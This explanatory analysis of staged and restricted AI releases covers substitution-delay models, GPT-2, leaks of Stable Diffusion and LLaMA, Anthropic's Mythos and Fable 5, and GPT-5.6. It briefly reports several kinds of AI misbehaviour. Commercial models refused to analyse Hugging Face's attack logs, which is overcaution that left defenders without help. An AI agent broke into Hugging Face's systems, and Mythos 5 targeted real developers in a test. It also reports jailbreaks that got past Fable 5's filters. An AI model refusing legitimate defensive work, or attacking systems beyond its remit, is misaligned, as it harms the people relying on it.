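If B is 0.3, publishing is better if adversaries would need less than about 1.2 years on average to find a substitute. If B is 0.1, that threshold falls to less than four months. If B is zero or negative, because opportunistic misuse and permanent losses equal or outweigh all the other benefits, withholding is better however fast adversaries are. If B is 1 or more, publishing is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

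The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year instead of 35%, withholding would prevent only 5% of the adversaries' harm, because a delay of about a year is small compared with the decades of harm that would then count. Commey's simulations all use a 35% rate, so they do not show how much the ranking depends on it.

### What the simulations found

The simulations compare all four policies. They model harm as rising faster than capability, so a large advantage for attackers is disproportionately bad. In the baseline, controlled access reaches 18% of defenders, a defenders-first window reaches 48%, and open weights reach all of them. Default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' output by 13%.

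With these values, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years. This policy scores −1.067, slightly better than safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum.

Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly across a chosen range for each input. Repeating this with narrower and wider ranges showed how much the result depended on them. Each policy was best somewhere in all three sets:

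| Policy | Share of wins, middle ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of cases, less than a quarter of its share with the wide ranges. These shares show how much of the space Commey chose to search favours each policy, and are not probabilities. Someone who thought severe misuse was likely could choose a space in which controlled access won far more often. Some of the wins were also tiny, and of the 642 that the defenders-first policy had among the 2,048 middle-range cases, 118 were close to ties.

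Although Commey built the model to study delay, the number of casual misusers and the value of ordinary use affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access ranked first in 25.3% of cases in the quarter where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, compared with 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most, and fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access grew.

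### Whether substitutes arrive at a constant rate

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the closest thing to a measured substitution time. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models AISI had tested matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

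This is not quite the λ in Commey's equations, because a determined adversary might steal a model sooner and a small defender might take much longer to get an open one running. But we can use it to test the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose the average wait is 5.5 months. With a constant rate, 42% of adversaries would have a substitute within three months, and 23% would still have none after eight. If everyone instead waits for an open model that arrives after exactly 5.5 months, nobody has a substitute at three months, and everyone could have one by eight.

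The value of a head start depends partly on how much the arrival time of adversaries' substitutes varies. With a six-month window and defenders who also need six months on average, the chance of success is 42% if adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate, but 60% if the substitute arrives on a fixed date. Two developers who agree on the average wait could therefore reach different decisions.

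Open releases also undermine the assumption that each group finds its substitute independently, because adversaries and defenders can both download a strong model the day a company publishes it. The groups would then differ mainly in how fast they can put it to use. Commey explores this case in an extension. With the other parameters at their baseline values, publishing at once is better than a defenders-first window only if defenders can use the weights sooner than adversaries.

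Falling costs are another shared cause. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how more efficient training brings a new ability first to the biggest spenders and later to developers with smaller budgets. On that account, a group's chance of having a substitute starts near zero and rises as prices fall, and the same advance in efficiency helps every group get one sooner.

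### Whether access is all or nothing

In Commey's model, a group has either an adequate substitute or none, but real substitutes are often partial. Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models in a joint British and American test of hacking ability but was still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Someone with K3 might have a good substitute for finding simple flaws but a poor one for exploiting difficult ones.

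Withholding is more effective when substitutes are only partial. If a substitute provided only 70% of the capability, release would add 57% rather than 39% for sophisticated adversaries after a year, and 65% rather than 50% for defenders.

Commey uses a July 2026 incident to show that defenders can have access to a hosted model in principle but not when they need it. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused.

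A restriction may also push people towards models that nobody monitors. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes argues that limiting open weights may reduce what authorities can see without reducing risk in proportion. Commey's equations have no separate term for this loss of information.

### Whether a company would choose the same policy

Commey ranks the policies as a social planner would, counting everyone's benefits and harms. A company, however, counts its profit and the share of the harm it has to bear. It may restrict a model for longer than is good for society because subscriptions bring in money whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. It may also publish too early to win users from a competitor, since most of the harm from misuse falls on the victims.

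Competition could shorten a window. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models release timing as a game between profit-seeking firms. If a release cost less than 1% of annual revenue, a firm typically followed its rival within one or two months. If it cost 4% to 6%, the firm typically followed within five or six months. At 1% to 3%, the firms' choices never settled into a stable pattern. The game does not include security, but it suggests that few companies would keep a finished model from the public for 1.72 years after a rival had launched.

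### A game of release timing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer whose choice is closer to a company's. The developer decides how long defenders can use a new model before everyone else, weighing the harm prevented against what it loses by waiting. Defenders and attackers then race over the same software flaws in weekly rounds.

The race starts out uneven. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes another nine weeks to reach all users. Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the model. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the chance of finding a flaw is 31%, so that step takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these average times:

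| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up the attacker by more than four weeks and the defender by three. Giving it only to the defender means the patch is ready before the exploit. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' models protects defenders, and that improving both models together does little. Across five generations of models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, equal access increased attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and barely changed the defenders' overall result.

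For Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. For each new model, some defenders-first window was best in 80% to 95% of simulations. These percentages overstate the certainty, because the weekly chances came from five simulated experts, all played by the same language model, and the simulations capture only the disagreement among those five. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on the losses from delay. They chose a value from a range in which a limited window comes out best, and a different value would change the window's length.

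The game differs most from Commey's model in that attackers cannot find a substitute during the window. At Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, sophisticated adversaries would have a 35% chance of getting one within the 24 weeks. The game also has no opportunists, no safeguards and no defenders outside the selected group, so it cannot show whether publishing the weights afterwards would be a good idea.

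### Whether publication helps attack or defence

Both models depend on how well each side can use what it gets, and an older argument is more helpful for judging that. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) responded to the debate over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Critics of the delay had borrowed a principle from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing helps there because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet.

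Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses have no vaccine. Attacks that use AI often exploit social habits. For example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

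So the same substitution rates could justify different releases. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws, although Landolt and colleagues' race model suggests they may need to start early. Early access to a model that imitates voices may achieve little, because potential victims cannot use it to protect themselves.

The balance may also change as models improve. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more investment by both sides in attacking and defending software favours attackers at first and defenders later. A plausible reason is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough leaves few for attackers to find. Landolt and colleagues' game does not test this, because each side's weekly chances of success are fixed by the model it holds and neither side can choose to invest more.

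Shevlane and Dafoe also say that publication most benefits people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. In Commey's terms, these people have a high q and a low λ. Publishing weights widens this group to include people who could not afford to train a model.

The two papers disagree about whether a developer should count what its competitors will probably publish. Commey includes rivals' releases in λ, along with theft and independent development. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude them, and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose the adversaries' rate is 0.95, of which 0.55 comes from rivals' open releases and 0.40 from everything else. If rivals' releases are counted, publishing adds 39% of the capability after a year. If they are excluded, it adds 67%. As with marginal risk, the lower figure suits one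 company's decision, unless its release would encourage others to publish. In that case, the company should use the higher figure, which also suits a rule for the whole industry.

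## What happened in releases made by stage or by audience

Some figures in the equations about delay can only come from real releases, such as how soon a comparable model appears and how many flaws defenders fix during a head start. AI developers have held models back on safety grounds since at least 2019, so there are now several cases to examine. In 2019 staged release meant publishing small versions of a model before the largest one, whereas in 2026 it usually meant giving the full model to a small audience before widening it.

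### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. This ability worried the company. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as possible misuses. Larger versions wrote better, so OpenAI released the model from smallest to largest. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

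Four university research groups could use the larger versions early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. They studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, how biased it was, and whether software could detect its output. Most other AI researchers had to wait along with the public.

OpenAI's staff watched websites and forums for misuse. The people they found discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November the staff had seen no significant steps towards misuse. Solaiman and colleagues accept that this is weak evidence about state agencies and other skilled groups, which are much harder to observe.

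Meanwhile, other people were building similar models. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews, describes four of these projects:

- In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model trained specifically to write fake news. They kept the largest version from the public until September but sent it to researchers who emailed them.
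- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and to a researcher at an AI safety institute. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.
- In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy that performed about as well as the original.
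- In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. Attackers had to wait about four to seven months before they could download something like the largest GPT-2, and companies such as Hugging Face and Nvidia held back their own versions. One reason the delay wasn't longer is that copying was cheap. The computing power for one training run cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and Google provided it free to Leahy and the Brown students. One of the students thought Google wanted to show how easily its chips could train such models.

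The restriction also encouraged some of the copying. The Grover team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get the access they needed, so they built their own models.

A model's size was a fairly loose guide to the danger OpenAI was worried about. Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news because of its training data, and readers trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by people. The group at Cornell University found that, beyond a certain size, enlarging GPT-2 did little to make its text harder for people to spot. A release schedule based on tests of persuasive writing might have put the models in a different order.

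### Two readings of GPT-2

On one reading, the delay worked. Misuse stayed rare, detection research had time to start, and other laboratories began to think about what they published. Google, Microsoft and Facebook later withheld models or parts of them, and an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that their concerns about risk came partly from the GPT-2 debate.

The other reading is that OpenAI exaggerated the danger. GPT-2 was a modest advance on existing models, its output was unreliable, and critics accused the company of using fear to advertise its research. A senior OpenAI employee partly supported this reading, telling Shevlane that the decision was symbolic as well as a precaution against misuse. The company expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to practise caution before it was needed.

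After August 2019, anyone could download the Brown students' copy, so OpenAI's release schedule no longer protected people from a model of that quality. OpenAI monitored for misuse and had still found nothing significant by early November. That suggests the danger from unskilled users was small, at least in the short term. It doesn't rule out misuse that was better hidden or slower to appear, since spammers need time to build a new tool into their work.

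Both readings could be partly right. OpenAI delayed access by several months, but the model was probably not very dangerous. The staged release may have been more useful as a rehearsal than as a delay, though the rehearsal's value depends on whether it changed how companies later handled stronger models.

### What happened to weights shared with a few

OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in 2020 instead of publishing successively larger versions, as it had with GPT-2. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing power to train, and Shevlane found that others took much longer to replicate it. This is some evidence that the resources needed to copy a model affect how long a restriction lasts. The API also let OpenAI monitor use and give researchers access without handing them the weights.

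Stability AI restricted Stable Diffusion by stage of development in 2022. It offered only a hosted version at first, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Because the company had planned to publish them anyway, the leak mainly reduced the time it had for checks and repairs. Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes several weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days would have been too short for it even without the leak.

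In 2023, Meta restricted its first LLaMA model by audience and purpose, offering the weights only to approved researchers. The weights leaked within about a week. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 500 recipients had an independent 1 in 200 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 92%.

Neither leak shows how much harm early access caused. People who later misused Stable Diffusion could have used the official download, and the LLaMA leak left no record of what each new user did with the model.

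Meta had more control over the 2022 public demonstration of its Galactica language model, and took it down within three days of launch after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Wide access had the benefit of quickly revealing a problem that a small pilot might have missed.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws and the lack of safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It instead gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, so users' ability to pay mattered less than in an ordinary launch.

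On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The selection therefore depended heavily on how many people relied on each organisation, as well as on whether Anthropic trusted it.

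According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in a previous version.

Fixing flaws in open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects itself, and by 22 May the results looked like this:

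| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports included some unchecked flaws because the maintainers had asked to see them directly. Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches. In its update, Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to report flaws more slowly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details.

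Anthropic also gives an average patching time of two weeks, which seems hard to reconcile with so few patches. The average may cover only flaws that already had patches, which would exclude the slowest cases. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the dates of each report and patch. This would not reveal how to attack anything, provided it left out the names of unpatched projects.

For comparison, the same update reports that business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source maintainers are often volunteers. The figures suggest that the number of people available to make repairs limited progress more than access to Mythos Preview did. They cover different kinds of flaw, however, so they don't show that the weaker model was better.

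### How large the jump in ability was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing something that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

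Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models as equal. Epoch AI explains that several used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more to find them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. On curl, a widely used program that people had already examined with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

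Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) also thought the model could find more flaws than earlier models could, even with a vaguer request. That would help less skilled users, both attackers and defenders.

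Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in exploiting flaws, which is also a more dangerous skill in an attacker's hands than finding them. Defenders could already do much of the searching with public models, though writing exploits helps them confirm that a flaw is real. A developer might therefore restrict exploitation and offer search more widely, if it could reliably separate the two.

Estimates of how soon rivals would catch up differ. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported on 14 May, five weeks after the launch, that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI's results make a full match doubtful, since GPT-5.5-Cyber was mostly GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. It was also available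 only to vetted users.

A model that anyone could download would matter more to attackers. AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that lag held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, was still far behind the leading US models in hacking tests.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

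Anthropic said in April that it would wait for better safeguards before releasing a model like Mythos Preview to the public. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. One week later it launched Fable 5, describing its new safeguards as robust enough for general release. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the move from a handful of organisations to the public had taken less than three months.

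The safeguards may have passed their final tests that week, or Anthropic may have accepted somewhat more risk. Outsiders cannot tell, because the company had not published in advance what test result would trigger the release. Anthropic reported afterwards that more than 1,000 hours of testing, in a programme that paid people to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous answers. AISI, however, had made progress towards one in a short test.

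Fable 5 launched nine weeks after Mythos Preview. Software companies usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so the restricted phase was too short for the normal repair process to finish, even for flaws reported on the first day of Glasswing. Fable 5's filters were supposed to keep the new hacking abilities from the public while repairs continued.

Anthropic also planned the launch around demand, which it expected to be high and hard to predict. It would include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until the company had enough computing power. This part of the staging was meant to manage capacity rather than misuse, although fewer users would also have meant fewer attackers.

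The US government's order of 12 June interrupted that plan. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many of them, including another developer's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

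On that evidence, the answers that prompted the order added almost no risk. But the government could still have worried that someone had got past the safeguards three days after launch, since a minor bypass may be a sign that a worse one exists. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so someone could get some of those requests through without reaching the model's dangerous abilities.

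The models returned in stages. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The new filter wrongly blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic later rewrote the biology filter's rules to let more harmless questions through.

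Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can discover it. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, so the dispute might have been shorter if the government had agreed to such a scale beforehand.

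### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

On 26 June OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first be available only to partners approved by the Trump administration, a limit the government had requested. OpenAI had about 20 such partners and did not name them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it also said the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty and the general jump in capability as reasons for a phased release. It objected to the government's part in the process, which it did not want to become "the long-term default". It expected to widen access within weeks.

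A model below its developer's threshold got a narrower first release than Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to everyone, with filters. Capability alone cannot explain that difference. The main change between 9 and 26 June was that the government became more willing to intervene.

Critics doubted that the intervention had a sound basis. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He was commenting on the order against Fable 5, not on GPT-5.6. ABC News reported that a broad group of cybersecurity experts had also criticised the government's actions.

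That criticism was about a different model, so it does not settle whether limiting GPT-5.6 was right. The government did not publish the tests or criteria behind its list, so outsiders cannot tell whether 20 customers were enough to find problems, or whether the limit ended because somebody had checked the model or because the politics had changed.

By September, with Mythos 5.1 and Astra, releases by audience had become common for models with advanced hacking abilities.

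### Whether staged release is worth its cost

The benefit of staging depends partly on how long the restriction lasts, and the cases differ widely:

| Model | What the developer restricted | Approximate duration | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Its largest version | Six months | Two students published a similar model |
| Stable Diffusion | The weights | 12 days | A leak |
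| LLaMA | Weights for anyone but approved researchers | One week | A leak |
| Mythos Preview | All public access to this class of model | Nine weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters |

Outsiders ended the first three restrictions, while Anthropic chose when to end the last. Two plausible reasons Anthropic kept control are that the weights stayed on servers it controlled and that training a rival model cost far more than copying GPT-2 had. Four cases are too few to say how much each contributed.

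Even a short delay can be useful if the developer learns something from it. OpenAI also released CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in stages. One employee told Shevlane that the staged release had revealed uses the company had not expected, such as steering image generators. Tests before release are likely to miss uses that nobody has thought of.

Opponents object that a restricted release may leave out the people who would learn most from the model. The lead developer of Grover argued that withholding GPT-2 from researchers was more dangerous than releasing it, because they needed the model to build defences. His team did turn Grover, its own fake-news generator, into a good detector. But a detector protects people only if websites run it and readers heed it. Researchers could also have studied GPT-2 without a public release.

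*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) offers a partial answer to the problem of selection by proposing that a neutral outside body choose the early users. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and the developer could not fill the group with friendly customers. No such body chose Glasswing's first participants.

A warning can also hurt the developer that gives it. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's April warnings about Mythos for alarming Washington. If caution leads a government to single out the cautious company, other developers may say less about what their models can do. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 caused milder problems, attracting accusations of hype and people who wanted to copy the model.

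Staging seems most worthwhile when a model is much more capable than any already available and the developer does not fully trust its own tests or safeguards. Mythos Preview meets both conditions fairly well for exploitation, but less clearly for finding flaws. GPT-2 met the second condition better than the first. When a model is only slightly better than those already in public use, a long restriction gives up more benefit for little protection, though a brief one may still catch faults with little loss of benefit.

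### What a quiet period can show

If little misuse follows a restricted release, the restriction may have worked or the model may never have been very dangerous. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is dangerous but restricted, the chance of a quiet period is 80%. If it is harmless, the chance is 95%, allowing for an occasional false alarm. After a quiet period, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

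0.5 × 0.80 ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

The quiet period has barely changed the estimate. Suppose the developer then releases the model without restrictions, and a dangerous model would have only a 20% chance of producing another quiet period. If this period is also quiet, the estimate falls from 46% to 15%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet period after wide release is more informative than one under restrictions.

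This helps to explain why GPT-2 is easier to judge than Mythos Preview. People could download GPT-2 while OpenAI was still watching for misuse. Fable 5, Anthropic's general release of the same class of model as Mythos Preview, came with filters. A lack of attacks through Fable 5 could therefore mean that the filters worked, that attackers were using something else, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

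The 19 days without Fable 5 make a poor natural experiment, even though the government, not Anthropic, chose when they began. The model had been public for only three days, too short a time to establish a normal rate of misuse. Attackers could also have switched to another model, and defenders lost access at the same time.

Comparing restricted models with unrestricted ones does not show whether restrictions reduce harm. Developers restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so restricted models could be involved in more attacks even if every restriction reduced harm. Companies that restrict their models may also monitor them more closely and so find more misuse. And no one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

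Leaks and misuse by selected users are especially easy to miss. Anthropic's two Glasswing updates report the number of flaws and participants but not of stolen accounts or cases of improper sharing, so they cannot show whether the group was secure. Trusted users can also cause problems unintentionally. In AISI's July hacking test, for example, Mythos 5 targeted real developers.

A developer could make the next case more informative by publishing its predictions before it restricts a model. It could say how many serious flaws it expects defenders to fix by a certain date, when it expects a comparable model to become widely available, and how much it expects attacks to rise then. If such a model became widely available and attacks did not rise, the developer would have reason to think it had overestimated the danger, though better defences could also be the reason.
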